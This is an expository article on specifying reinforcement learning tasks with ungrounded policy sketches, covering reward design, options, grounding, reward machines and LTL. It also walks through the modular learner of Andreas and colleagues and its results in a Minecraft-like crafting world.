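# Specifying Reinforcement Learning Tasks with Ungrounded Symbolic Sketches

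## How a task is specified to a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The designer, the person who wants a particular behaviour from the agent, usually specifies the task through the reward. Some designers add demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task. Since 2017, some have also added policy sketches, which are short lists of named steps, such as "get wood, use toolshed", that don't explain what the names mean. How much a sketch can contribute depends on what the reward already does.

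### States, actions and rewards

In a simple example, an agent moves on a five-by-five grid with a tree in one corner and a workshop in the opposite corner. It starts on the middle square, and its task is to gather wood at the tree and carry it to the workshop. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the agent's square and whether the agent holds wood, so there are 25 × 2 = 50 states. An *action* is a choice open to the agent at each time step. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or choose "use", which picks up wood at the tree and delivers it at the workshop. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, here 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the agent's rule of behaviour, which assigns a probability to each action in every state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It ends with a delivery or after 100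 actions, and the agent then starts again from the middle.

Researchers call a set-up of this kind a Markov decision process, or MDP. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S and A are the sets of states and actions, r is the reward function, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to include the wood. If it recorded only the agent's square, "use" at the workshop would give a reward of 1 on some visits and 0 on others, depending on what had happened earlier.

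The agent tries to maximise the *discounted return*, which counts later rewards for less than earlier ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The shortest route in the grid takes 14 actions: four moves to the tree, one "use", eight moves to the workshop and another "use". With γ = 0.9, the single reward of 1 is worth 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. An agent that delivers on its thirtieth action gets 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05. Discounting therefore favors the shorter route, even though the task doesn't explicitly require speed.

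The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the reward function, and has to learn about both by acting. This seems reasonable for the transition probabilities, but Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that somebody had to program the reward function, even for a robot in the real world. The designer therefore always knows something about the task that the agent must learn by trial and error unless it is told.

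### Why rare rewards are hard to learn from

A reward that arrives only on completion of the task is a *sparse reward*. It has the merit of being hard to misread, since the designer wanted wood at the workshop and only wood at the workshop pays. The trouble comes at the start of training, when the agent acts more or less at random. Take Q-learning, a common method, which keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in state s. After each action it corrects one entry:

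Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. If the table starts at zero and every reward so far has been zero, the bracket is also zero, so even ten thousand failed episodes leave the table unchanged. The first delivery changes a single entry, the one for "use" at the workshop with wood in hand, and the agent needs further visits to spread that value back along the route.

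The wait for a first reward grows very steeply with the number of steps in the task. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) introduced a larger crafting world, modelled on the game Minecraft, in which making a bed takes four steps: get wood, use the toolshed, get grass, use the workbench. Suppose that random behaviour completes each step, once the earlier ones are done, with probability 1/20. The chance of completing all four in one episode is then (1/20)⁴, or one in 160,000. At 100 actions an episode, one success takes 16 million actions on average, and slightly more than one in three agents will still have seen no reward by then. Under the same assumption, a two-step task needs about 400 episodes and a five-step task 3.2 million. The figure of 1/20 is only an illustration, but Andreas and colleagues did find that an agent starting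 with a random policy essentially never reached the reward on their tasks of four or five steps.

A *shaping reward* is extra reward for intermediate progress. If the designer gives a small bonus for each of the four steps, the agent finds the first bonus about once in 20 episodes. Once it can do that step reliably, it finds the second after about 20 more, and so on. In the best case, finding all four takes about 80 episodes (20 + 20 + 20 + 20), plus whatever practice each step needs, compared with about 160,000 (20 × 20 × 20 × 20) without the bonuses.

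The bonuses can also change which policy has the highest return, because they are added to the task reward. In the small grid, suppose that picking up wood gives a bonus of 0.1 and that "use" at the tree also puts wood back down. An agent that has just picked up wood is nine actions from delivering it, which is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. If it instead keeps putting the wood down and picking it up again for the rest of the episode, its return is about 0.47. The policy with the highest return therefore never visits the workshop. A smaller bonus, or one given only once per episode, would avoid this, but the designer has to notice the problem first.

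### Defining success and guiding the search

A specification can define success, by ranking finished policies from better to worse, and it can guide the search, by making a good policy easier to find. The sparse reward in the grid defines success completely but gives the search almost no guidance. The bonus for wood was meant to guide the search but changed the definition of success. One way to tell whether part of a specification defines success is to ask whether deleting it after training would change the ranking of the possible policies. If it would, that part belongs to the definition.

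The two jobs are distinct even within the reward function. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that countless reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour, but the choice among them strongly affects how fast an agent learns it. In the grid, for example, the best policy is still the 14-action route if a penalty of 1 for every action until delivery replaces the reward of 1 for delivery. With this penalty and a Q-table that starts at zero, each action the agent tries soon has a negative estimate while untried actions remain at zero, so an agent that picks the highest entry keeps trying new actions. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason step penalties produce rapid exploration.

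Zhou and colleagues also show that a reward can easily fail to specify the intended task even when it ranks outcomes correctly. They took a textbook grid of a dozen or so squares, including a goal and a lava square, and considered rewards that rank lava lowest, ordinary squares in between and the goal highest. They call one policy better than another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit the lava, with a strict difference somewhere. Of 1,000 randomly drawn rewards with the correct ranking, 90.5% led to a policy that some other policy beat. One of their hand-picked examples gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary square and 0 for the goal, with γ = 0.9. Wandering forever then has a return of −0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −9, compared with −1 for lava, so the agent has little reason to stay out of the lava. Their remedy for such tasks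 is to make the goal worth more, and the lava worth less, than wandering forever.

A designer sometimes also does well to give the agent a goal different from the designer's own, which remains the standard for judging the result. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) starts from earlier results showing that this can help when the agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals. For instance, if an agent plans only three moves ahead, its plans can't reach a delivery fourteen actions away, so rewarding it for getting closer to the tree may well produce more deliveries than rewarding it for deliveries.

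*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on when rewards can express goals, distinguishes the designer, who holds the preferences, from the agent, which does the maximising, and allows that the designer may observe more than the agent does. This distinction matters for judging any method of specification because the task reward is only the designer's attempt to write down a preference, and it may leave things out. In the small grid, 420 different routes take the minimum of 14 actions (six ways to the tree times 70 ways on to the workshop), and all of them earn the same return. If the designer would like the agent to avoid a particular square, the reward won't help when routes through that square are just as short. Which of the 420 routes the agent ends up following depends on how the search went. Guidance can therefore affect behaviour that the reward leaves open, and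 I expect a list of steps to have most of its effect there or in the search itself.

### Options and the supervision they need

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning*, an old way to guide the search, lets the agent choose among whole stretches of behaviour instead of single actions. Its standard formalism comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which defines an *option* as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy it follows while it runs, and β gives, for each state, the probability that it stops there. The paper's example is an option for opening a door. It may start only where there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it stops when the door is open. When an option stops, the agent chooses the next one.

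Suppose an agent in the crafting world already has five working options, including the four needed for a bed. Choosing at random, it picks the right sequence of four once in 5⁴ = 625 attempts, compared with once in 160,000 in the earlier calculation. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists further benefits. The agent can trace a good or bad outcome back to a few large decisions instead of hundreds of small ones, and it can reuse an option from one task in another.

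The same survey also describes the drawbacks of options. Single actions can always represent an optimal policy, but a fixed set of options may rule it out. For example, a ready-made skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. Dividing a task into subtasks that fit it badly can slow learning. If nobody supplies the options, finding them may take more experience than solving the task without them, so the search is worthwhile mainly when the agent will face many tasks that share the same parts.

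Sutton and colleagues learned options from subgoal rewards. In a grid of rooms joined by hallways, they gave each option a value of 1 for ending in its target hallway and 0 for ending anywhere else outside the room. An agent that behaved purely at random learned estimates that were reliably close to the correct values. However, they assumed the subgoals were given and did not address who provides them. In their review of later work, Andreas and colleagues found that most methods still relied on some intermediate signal, such as a reward for exploring or for completing a subtask that the designer had predefined. Other methods extracted reusable pieces from demonstrations or from policies that an agent had already learned. A few, such as Bacon and Precup's option-critic method, learn options from the task reward alone, so the agent again faces the problem of finding that reward.

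### Connecting symbols to the world

A subgoal reward for "get wood" requires a way to detect when the agent has wood. The learning algorithm doesn't use the meaning of the words, so it would treat "subtask 3" in the same way. *Grounding* is the link between a symbol and the states or behaviour it stands for. One can ground "get wood" in states, by specifying which ones count as having wood, or in behaviour, by supplying a policy that fetches it. The option for opening a door is grounded in states by its stopping rule and in behaviour by its policy.

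Toro Icarte and colleagues make the first kind explicit with a *labelling function*. It takes one step of experience (a state, an action and the state that followed) and returns the set of symbols that are true at that step. Their example is an office laid out as a grid, with symbols for coffee, mail, the office, breakable decorations and four marked places. When the agent steps onto the coffee square, the function returns the symbol for coffee. Their reward machine takes these symbols as input and gives reward according to the order in which they occur, so it can express a task such as "bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration". If the labelling function had no symbol for decorations, the machine could not penalise breaking them.

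In a grid, a labelling function is a few lines of code that compare coordinates or check an inventory. For a robot that sees through a camera, the designer may need a trained classifier to decide whether the gripper holds wood, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong. Andreas and colleagues noted that hand-made subgoals work only where the state description is simple or structured enough for someone to engineer suitable reward signals. They asked whether the grounding was needed, or whether it would be enough to give the learner the names and order of a task's parts and let it work out from the task reward what each part involves.

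## What a policy sketch says and leaves out

To find out, Andreas and colleagues gave the learner only the names and their order. A *policy sketch* is a sequence of symbols attached to a task, and all the symbols come from a fixed vocabulary that the tasks share. In their notation, every task takes place in the same environment, with the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. A task τ adds its own reward function R_τ and its own distribution ρ_τ over starting states. The sketch is one further item:

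K_τ = (b_τ1, b_τ2, …), where each b belongs to the vocabulary B

Adding the sketch does not change the reward function or the starting states, so the reward for making a plank, for example, is still sparse. For each symbol, the learner keeps one *subpolicy*, a piece of learned behaviour that it reuses in every task whose sketch contains that symbol. It runs the subpolicies in the order of the sketch and learns from the task rewards what each one should do.

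### The ten crafting tasks

In the crafting world, the agent walks around a grid, faces an object and chooses "use". Using a raw material puts it in the agent's inventory, and using a workshop turns what the agent carries into something else. The appendix by Andreas and colleagues lists ten tasks:

| Sketch | Task |
|---|---|
| get wood, use toolshed | make plank |
| get wood, use workbench | make stick |
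| get grass, use factory | make cloth |
| get grass, use toolshed | make rope |
| get iron, get wood, use factory | make bridge |
| get wood, use toolshed, get grass, use workbench | make bed |
| get wood, use workbench, get iron, use toolshed | make axe |
| get wood, use workbench, get iron, use workbench | make shears |
| get iron, get wood, use factory, use bridge | get gold |
| get wood, use workbench, get iron, use toolshed, use axe | get gem |

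The ten sketches have 32 entries in total but use only eight different symbols. "Get wood" appears in eight tasks, while "use bridge" and "use axe" appear in one each. Some sketches extend others by one symbol. The sketch for gold is the sketch for a bridge followed by "use bridge", and the sketch for a gem is the sketch for an axe followed by "use axe".

Other accounts of these tasks sometimes name different workshops. A figure in the 2017 paper has the agent build its bridge at a workbench, and slides for a talk by Andreas and colleagues illustrate planks and sticks with "use saw" and "use axe". *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) reuses the tasks with the workshops from the appendix. Changing a workshop's name affects the learner only if it changes which tasks share a symbol. For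 example, the bridge shares a subpolicy with cloth because both sketches contain "use factory", but it would share one with sticks if its sketch contained "use workbench" instead.

The English names also only roughly describe what a subpolicy has to do. The sketch for gold ends with "use bridge" and has no symbol for picking up the gold. Since the agent gets its reward only for the gold, the "use bridge" subpolicy has to learn to cross the water and then pick up the gold.

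### What remains when parts are removed

Suppose the designer replaces the eight names with the numbers 1 to 8, so that a plank becomes (1, 4), a stick (1, 5) and a rope (2, 4). This doesn't change the learner's problem, because the learner uses a symbol only to look up a subpolicy. It can still exploit the fact that planks and sticks begin the same way and that planks and rope end the same way. In *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) write that the tokens of a sketch "have no meaning, except equal tokens represent the same task".

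*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates ungrounded language with a boss who tells you to get the "dax" and then throw away the "blick". The employee already understands "get" and "throw away", but a sketch learner has to work those out too.

If the designer keeps the names but removes the task rewards, any behaviour fits the sketches. The agent could treat "get wood" as standing still and "use toolshed" as walking to the nearest wall without contradicting any of the ten lists. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that no program can therefore compile a sketch into a reward function, so the designer has to provide the reward separately. But deleting the sketch after training doesn't change the ranking of the possible policies, because the sketch guides the search and does not define success.

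Sharing symbols between tasks matters almost as much as the reward. If every task had private symbols, a plank would be (1, 2), a stick (3, 4), cloth (5, 6) and so on. The learner would know how many parts each task has and that two of the parts of making shears are the same, but little else. It would have to learn 31 subpolicies instead of eight, and practice making planks would no longer help it make sticks. Knowing the number of parts is of some use, since Andreas and colleagues train on tasks with short sketches first, but it doesn't fix where one part ends and the next begins. When making a plank, the first subpolicy could fetch the wood and also take it to the toolshed, leaving the second with nothing to do. In the actual list, "use bridge" and "use axe" are already private symbols, so the learner has only one task for learning each.

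The case is harder when the agent could succeed by a shorter route than the one in the sketch. Andreas and colleagues also tested mazes of rooms, where some doors need a key and the symbols are "left", "right", "up" and "down". They guarantee that the sketched route works, but there may be other, possibly shorter, routes. One maze sketch is "left, up, right". If the rooms lie on a regular grid, the goal is the room directly above the start, and the agent could reach it in one move if a door joined the two. An agent that took this door would earn the full reward, and discounting would favour it over an agent that followed the sketch. Under the specification, the short cut is a success, even if the designer had some reason to prefer the detour.

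In practice the agent will probably take the detour anyway. It has to begin with the subpolicy for "left", which is also used for the tasks "left, left" and "left, down". This subpolicy receives a description of the agent's surroundings but not the name of the task, so if it learned to go up first, it would tend to hurt performance on the other tasks.

The crafting tasks have the same feature. According to the notes that Toro Icarte and colleagues added to the task list, six of the ten tasks let the agent collect some material at a different point in the sequence. A bridge, for example, needs iron and wood in either order, but the sketch puts iron first. If a tree is beside the starting point and the iron is far away, the agent may have to walk past the tree and come back for the wood. A sketch does not change which policy is best, but Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching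 Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, warn that sketches might exclude optimal policies for this kind of reason.

### How sketches differ from related formalisms

*Hierarchical abstract machines* are the closest earlier approach to policy sketches. Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, define such a machine as a program that limits which actions the agent may take in each state and leaves some choices open for learning. One of their machines moves the agent along a hallway until its sensors detect an intersection or the end of the hallway. If it meets an obstacle, the agent has to learn whether to back away or follow the wall. The machine's transitions depend on features of the environment, so the designer specifies when a step is over, whereas a learner given a sketch has to find that out. With this extra knowledge, Parr and Russell's learner needed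 270,000 iterations on a navigation problem with about 3,600 states to reach a level of performance that ordinary Q-learning reached after nine million.

*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Toro Icarte and colleagues write the task of making rope as

◇(got_grass ∧ ◇used_toolshed)

where ◇ means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". A labelling function determines when the agent has got grass or used the toolshed, so the formula is true or false of any recorded episode, and the agent can get a reward of 1 at the moment it becomes true. A sketch has no truth value. Without a grounding, nobody can look at a recording and decide whether the agent followed "1, 4". LTL can also express more than a fixed order, including "iron and wood, in either order, and then the factory". *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations* (2018)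 makes the same comparison, noting that sketches support only subtasks that follow one another.

A *planning model* lists each action's conditions and effects. For example, it might list wood as a condition for using the toolshed and a plank as the effect. A planner can use this information to work out the steps to a new goal. A sketch contains only the finished plan, so the designer has to write a new sketch for each new task.

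*Natural-language instructions* look the most like sketches, since "get wood, use toolshed" is almost English. In the earlier work on instructions that Andreas and colleagues discuss, a system translated a sentence into a sequence of symbolic actions, which a hard-coded interpreter then executed. With a sketch, the designer provides the symbolic sequence and the learner has to learn the interpreter. The learner also can't use the ordinary meanings of the words. In a sketch, "get wood" and "fetch timber" would be two unrelated symbols with separate subpolicies, even though a person would read them as the same instruction.

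*Hand-drawn goal images* share little with policy sketches apart from the name. In *RT-Sketch*, by Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, a user draws how a tabletop should look when the robot has finished, and the robot acts to match the drawing. The drawing shows none of the steps, whereas a policy sketch lists steps without describing the final scene. Sundaresan and colleagues mention the similarity in name. They trained their robot by imitation, on about 80,000 recorded demonstrations, because they found it hard to define a reward for how well a scene matches a drawing.

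### A scale of grounding

These comparisons mostly turn on how much the designer supplies about the meaning of the symbols. The possibilities form a rough scale, here for the task of making a plank:

| Level of grounding | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|
| Bare symbols | The list "get wood, use toolshed", and a reward for a finished plank |
| Labelled examples | The list, and recordings marked at each moment for whether the agent has wood and whether it has used the toolshed |
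| Full labelling function | The list, and a program or classifier that answers both questions in any state |
| Subgoal rewards | A way to detect each step, and an amount of reward for it |

The level depends on what the designer supplies, not on the notation. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti et al., 2026) uses LTL formulas but withholds the labelling function from the agent. The agent sees images of a grid and gets a reward of 1 when it satisfies the formula, −1 when it makes the formula impossible to satisfy, and 0 otherwise. The symbols for objects such as an egg or a door are therefore at the bottom of the scale, although operators such as "until" keep their fixed meaning. The environment still uses the true labels to calculate the reward, so the designer doesn't have to explain the symbols to the agent but still has to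 detect success. The same is true of a sketch and its task reward.

With labelled examples, the designer no longer needs a separate task reward. Li and colleagues train a classifier on the examples, and the agent calculates its own rewards from the classifier's output. They used 350 recordings for a simulated robot with drawers and boxes, and 5,000 recordings of 100 steps each for a small grid, which meant labelling half a million steps for the grid alone. A hand-written program produced the labels in both cases. Li and colleagues note that people could do the labelling instead, but the experiments don't measure how much work that would be.

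A full labelling function removes the need to learn the symbols from examples, but the designer has to write or train it for every environment. Krug and Neider (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that the function must be general enough for many tasks and specific enough for each one, so the designer either keeps extending it or tries to cover every possible task from the start. In the crafting world, for example, a function that detects wood, iron and grass covers the materials in the ten tasks, but a new task that involves stone would need another detector.

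A designer who rewards subgoals also has to choose the size of each reward. In an example by Krug and Neider, a robot earns 1 for visiting one office, 2 for then visiting a second, and 10 for returning to its starting point. Jothimurugan and colleagues list what a designer has to decide in such cases, including how much a subgoal should count compared with breaking a constraint, what to do when the agent can reach a subgoal in several ways, and how to stop it from collecting the same reward repeatedly. The agent that keeps picking up and putting down wood is an example of the last problem.

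Moving up the scale also changes the effect of misinterpreting a symbol. With bare symbols, an odd interpretation of "get wood" may slow learning or lead to a roundabout route, but the task reward still depends on the plank. When the agent or a program calculates the reward from grounded symbols, a wrong grounding changes what counts as success. If a classifier mistakes grass for wood, the agent can earn its reward for collecting grass.

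### The two claims for sketches

Andreas and colleagues make two claims about sketches, which are at the bottom of this scale. The first is that sketches provide many of the learning benefits of detailed supervision, such as subgoal rewards. Their experiments compared their learner with others that had no sketches or used the same sketches differently. None of the methods received subgoal rewards, so the comparisons can show that sketches help, but not how much of the benefit of detailed supervision they provide.

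The second claim is that sketches are much easier to produce. They require no changes to the environment or the reward function, and Andreas and colleagues say that non-experts can easily provide them. The ten crafting sketches contain only 32 entries in total, but whoever wrote them had to know that wood and iron become a bridge at the factory, and had to use the same symbol for the same behaviour in every task. Andreas and colleagues don't measure how long this takes or how often a non-expert would get it wrong.

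## How policies are learned from sketches

In the method of Andreas and colleagues, each name in a sketch refers to a subpolicy, which is a small neural network. The networks start with random weights, so at first nothing in the "get wood" network relates to wood.

### One network per symbol

The subpolicy for a symbol b, π_b, takes a description of the current state and gives a probability for each action. The crafting world has five ordinary actions (up, down, left, right and "use"). Andreas and colleagues add a sixth, STOP, which ends the subpolicy's turn. Each subpolicy is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. *TACO* (2018), which trains agents from demonstrations in the same world, describes the state with 1,076 yes-or-no features. With an input of that size, a subpolicy has about 139,000 adjustable weights, and the eight subpolicies together have just over a million.

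To make a plank, the agent starts with the "get wood" network and draws an action from its output at every time step. When it draws STOP, a pointer moves to the second entry of the sketch, and the agent then draws its actions from the "use toolshed" network. The second network's only input is the state, which includes the contents of the inventory, so it receives no separate message about how the first network ended.

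The agent's situation is therefore a pair made up of the state s and the active symbol bᵢ, and it changes in one of two ways:

(s, bᵢ) → (s′, bᵢ) with probability Σₐ π_bᵢ(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

(s, bᵢ) → (s, bᵢ₊₁) with probability π_bᵢ(STOP | s)

The upper line covers ordinary actions, which can change the state but not the symbol. The lower line covers STOP, which changes only the symbol. Suppose the agent is facing a tree, and the "get wood" network gives "use" a probability of 0.7 and STOP a probability of 0.1. With probability 0.7, the agent picks up wood and "get wood" stays active. With probability 0.1, the agent stays facing the tree without any wood, and "use toolshed" becomes active.

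What the agent does next depends on both the state and the current symbol. On the same square with the same inventory, it may head for the tree under one symbol and for the toolshed under another. The pointer keeps the agent's place in the sketch, which matters when a symbol appears more than once. The sketch for shears contains "use workbench" twice, and STOP leads to "get iron" the first time and to the end of the sketch the second time.

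These subpolicies are options in the sense of Sutton, Precup and Singh, with two simplifications. The agent can start one in any state, so nobody has to define where "get wood" makes sense. The network also learns the probability of STOP along with those of the other actions, so there is no separate stopping rule. Learning when to stop makes the start of training harder, because a network with random weights gives the six actions, including STOP, roughly equal probabilities. "Get wood" therefore runs for only about five ordinary actions before it stops, and the agent won't reach a tree in that time unless one is very close.

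### Learning from the reward at the end

Training aims to maximise the sum of the expected discounted returns over all tasks. Andreas and colleagues use a *policy gradient* method. The agent runs a batch of episodes, then changes the weights so that actions followed by a better return than expected become more likely, and actions followed by a worse one become less likely. Suppose the agent took action aᵢ in state sᵢ during task τ, while symbol b was active. This step contributes the following to the change in the weights of π_b:

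∇ log π_b(aᵢ | sᵢ) × (qᵢ − c_τ(sᵢ))

The factor on the left is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. qᵢ is the discounted return from that point to the end of the episode. The agent gets no reward for picking up wood, but qᵢ includes rewards that arrive after the subpolicy has stopped, so "get wood" gets credit for a plank that the agent finishes under "use toolshed".

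The *critic* c_τ(sᵢ) estimates the expected return from state sᵢ in task τ. Subtracting this estimate from the observed return makes the updates less noisy. It doesn't change their average direction, because the estimate doesn't depend on which action the agent chose. After each batch, the learner also adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the observed returns.

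One critic is enough for a single policy and a single task. When tasks share subpolicies, Andreas and colleagues keep one critic per task, because the expected return from the same state depends on the task. "Get wood" runs in eight of the ten tasks, and each has its own reward function. If the agent is beside a tree with the toolshed close by and the workbench on the far side of the map, the expected return is high for a plank and low for a stick. A critic given only the state and the active symbol could do no better than estimate an average of the two. They call the method *decoupled* because the critics no longer correspond to the policies. The crafting world, for example, has eight subpolicies and ten critics.

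### An update for "get wood"

Suppose the agent tries to make a plank in one episode and a stick in another, both on this map. In both episodes it faces the tree and samples the action "use" while "get wood" is active. It makes the plank on the fifth action, counting this one, so the return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. It makes the stick on the thirteenth, so the return is 0.9¹², or about 0.28. The agent has failed at both tasks on some earlier attempts, so the two critics' estimates are only 0.50 for the plank and 0.20 for the stick. A critic shared by the two tasks would converge to the average, 0.35.

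| Task | Return | Task's own critic | Difference | Shared critic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plank | 0.66 | 0.50 | +0.16 | 0.35 | +0.31 |
| Stick | 0.28 | 0.20 | +0.08 | 0.35 | −0.07 |

With separate critics, both episodes make "use" more likely. If the six actions start equally likely, the standard formula raises the score of the chosen action by 5/6 of the difference and lowers each of the other five by 1/6. Together, the two episodes raise the score of "use" by 0.20 and lower each of the others by 0.04. With a step size of 1, the probability of "use" in this state rises from about 17% to 20%. The real updates are much smaller and average over a batch of 2,000. They also change the network's weights, which affects its behaviour in similar states.

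With the shared critic, the reward for the successful stick is lower than the critic's estimate, so the update makes picking up wood less likely. If a batch contains one plank and one stick, the errors cancel and the total is +0.24, the same as with separate critics. But if a batch happens to contain two sticks and no plank, the total is −0.14 with the shared critic and +0.16 with separate ones.

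This noise greatly affects performance. Slides for a talk by Andreas and colleagues give an average reward of 0.40 with one critic per subpolicy and 0.89 with one per task. They also tried simpler critics. With a single constant in place of the critic, the learner reached less than half the full version's performance after three million episodes. Letting the estimate depend on the task or the state helped, and letting it depend on both worked best.

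The plank episode also updates "use toolshed", and the stick episode updates "use workbench", but "get wood" is the only policy that both episodes update. This sharing is especially important for long tasks because the discount factor is 0.9. If getting a gem takes 50 actions, the first action's return is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, compared with 0.39 for a plank that takes ten. A successful gem episode therefore barely changes "get wood", and the agent probably learns to collect wood mostly by making planks and sticks.

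### Choosing which task to practise

An agent that can't yet collect wood would waste nearly every episode it spent on the gem. Andreas and colleagues therefore use a *curriculum*, a rule for choosing the next task to practise. It starts with short sketches and raises the maximum length by one step whenever each task within the limit reaches an average reward of 0.8. The crafting world has no one-step tasks, so training begins with the four two-step tasks.

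Within the length limit, the agent spends more time on tasks it does badly. It picks each task with probability proportional to 1 minus its current average reward. If the averages for plank, stick, cloth and rope are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, so rope gets 47% of the episodes and plank 7%. Both parts of the curriculum helped. The agent learned slowly when it chose uniformly among tasks of the permitted length.

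If training stays on the short tasks for too long, the subpolicies may fit those tasks and fail on others. In the two-step tasks, for example, "get wood" always comes first, so the agent begins it at its starting position with an empty inventory. To build a bridge, the agent has to begin "get wood" from wherever it found the iron.

The list of crafting tasks suits this curriculum unusually well. The two-step tasks use five of the eight symbols, and each later task adds at most one more. "Get iron" first appears in the bridge task, "use bridge" in the gold task and "use axe" in the gem task, while the bed, axe and shears tasks add none. In the earlier illustration, an agent starting from scratch needs about 3.2 million episodes to complete a five-step task such as the gem, but about 20 if four of the five subpolicies already work reliably.

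A shaping reward would bring a similar saving, and in a similar way. The reward for making a plank helps the agent learn to make a bed, much as a bonus for the first two steps of the bed would. Likewise, the reward for making a bridge helps it learn to get the gold. The agent gets no intermediate rewards within a task, but the designer still has to supply rewards for the short tasks. Andreas and colleagues don't test a set of tasks that are all long, where the agent would have no short tasks to learn from.

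### Results in the crafting world

Andreas and colleagues compared the modular learner with several others. The *independent* learner trains a separate network for each task and does not use the sketches. The *joint* learner trains one network for all tasks, which also receives an encoding of the whole sketch. Bacon and Precup's option-critic method searches for useful options without sketches. The table shows how often each learner completed its tasks after training. The last two columns are for tasks left out of training.

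| Learner | Use of the sketch | All ten tasks | New tasks, with sketch | New tasks, no sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | One subpolicy per symbol | 89% | 77% | 76% |
| Joint | Extra input to one network | 49% | 1% | – |
| Option-critic | None | 47% | – | 42% |
| Independent | None | 44% | – | under 10% |

The gap on the ten tasks is large and seems to come from the longer ones. A learner that always finished the four two-step tasks and never finished a longer one would score 40%. The three comparison learners scored only slightly above this, so they may have learned little beyond the short tasks. The curriculum doesn't explain the gap, because Andreas and colleagues also used it to train the joint and independent learners, which performed best that way.

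The modular learner's average reward rises in sharp steps, each following an increase in the permitted length. The learner eventually does well on every task, including those with a symbol that none of the short tasks use. Training still takes many episodes. The curves run to about three million, or roughly 300,000 per task if the agent divided its time evenly.

The modular learner also did better than a method, in the tradition of Parr and Russell's abstract machines, that splits the estimated return into parts for the different subtasks. Andreas and colleagues attribute this to the strong assumptions that such methods make about the reward function and the description of the state. Their learner avoids those assumptions because its subpolicies don't have to estimate returns.

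### Why the joint learner fails

The joint learner is the most informative comparison because it receives the same sketches as the modular learner. It completes only 49% of its tasks, barely more than the learners that receive no sketch, so the information in the sketches isn't enough to explain the modular learner's success.

A network that takes the whole sketch as an input can learn the tasks without using the sketch's structure. With only ten different sketches, it can treat each one as a task label and learn a separate behaviour for each, even though the sketches for planks and sticks both begin with "get wood". The modular learner has to use the same "get wood" network for both tasks. The sketch helps by limiting which policies the modular learner can represent.

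In the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Crawshaw (2020) describes choosing what to share between tasks as a balance. With too much sharing, progress on one task damages another, and with too little, the tasks can't benefit from each other's experience. The joint learner shares everything and the independent learner shares nothing, while the sketches determine where the modular learner shares and where it keeps tasks apart.

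The modular learner also has two other advantages over the joint one. It has eight networks instead of one, and it has a pointer that keeps its place in the list. The number of networks is unlikely to be decisive, since the independent learner has ten and scores 44%. The pointer is harder to rule out, because it always identifies the active symbol for the modular learner, while the joint learner has to infer the next step from the state. Andreas and colleagues mention a variant in which the subpolicies share weights and the network receives a code for the active symbol. Comparing this variant with the joint learner in the crafting world would show how much the pointer contributes.

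A later experiment also found that the form of an instruction can matter as much as its content. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a simulated agent to push coloured objects around a table according to 600 written instructions. One version read the words in order, while another received a list of numbers that encoded the full sentence without loss. On instructions held out at random, the version that read words completed 21.5 per episode and the other completed 5.8. A harder test used only instructions with the word "red" in the first half, all of which had been excluded from training. The two versions then completed 8.1 and 0.8 per episode. Unlike a sketch learner, this agent received a reward for each completed instruction.

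### New tasks with and without a sketch

For the last two columns of the table, Andreas and colleagues held out the bed and axe tasks and trained on the other eight. In the *zero-shot* test, the agent received a new task's sketch and ran its existing subpolicies in the sketch's order, with no further training. The modular learner completed 77% of its attempts and the joint learner 1%. A new sketch is an unfamiliar input to the joint learner, which had seen only eight others.

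In the *adaptation* test, the agent received no sketch and had to find a suitable sequence of symbols by trial and error. It used ordinary reinforcement learning, but chose among symbols instead of single actions. Eight symbols in four places give 4,096 possible sequences, and more than one may work. This search is much smaller than solving a four-step task with single actions, which took 160,000 episodes on average in the earlier illustration. The modular learner reached 76%, almost as much as with the sketch, while option-critic reached 42%.

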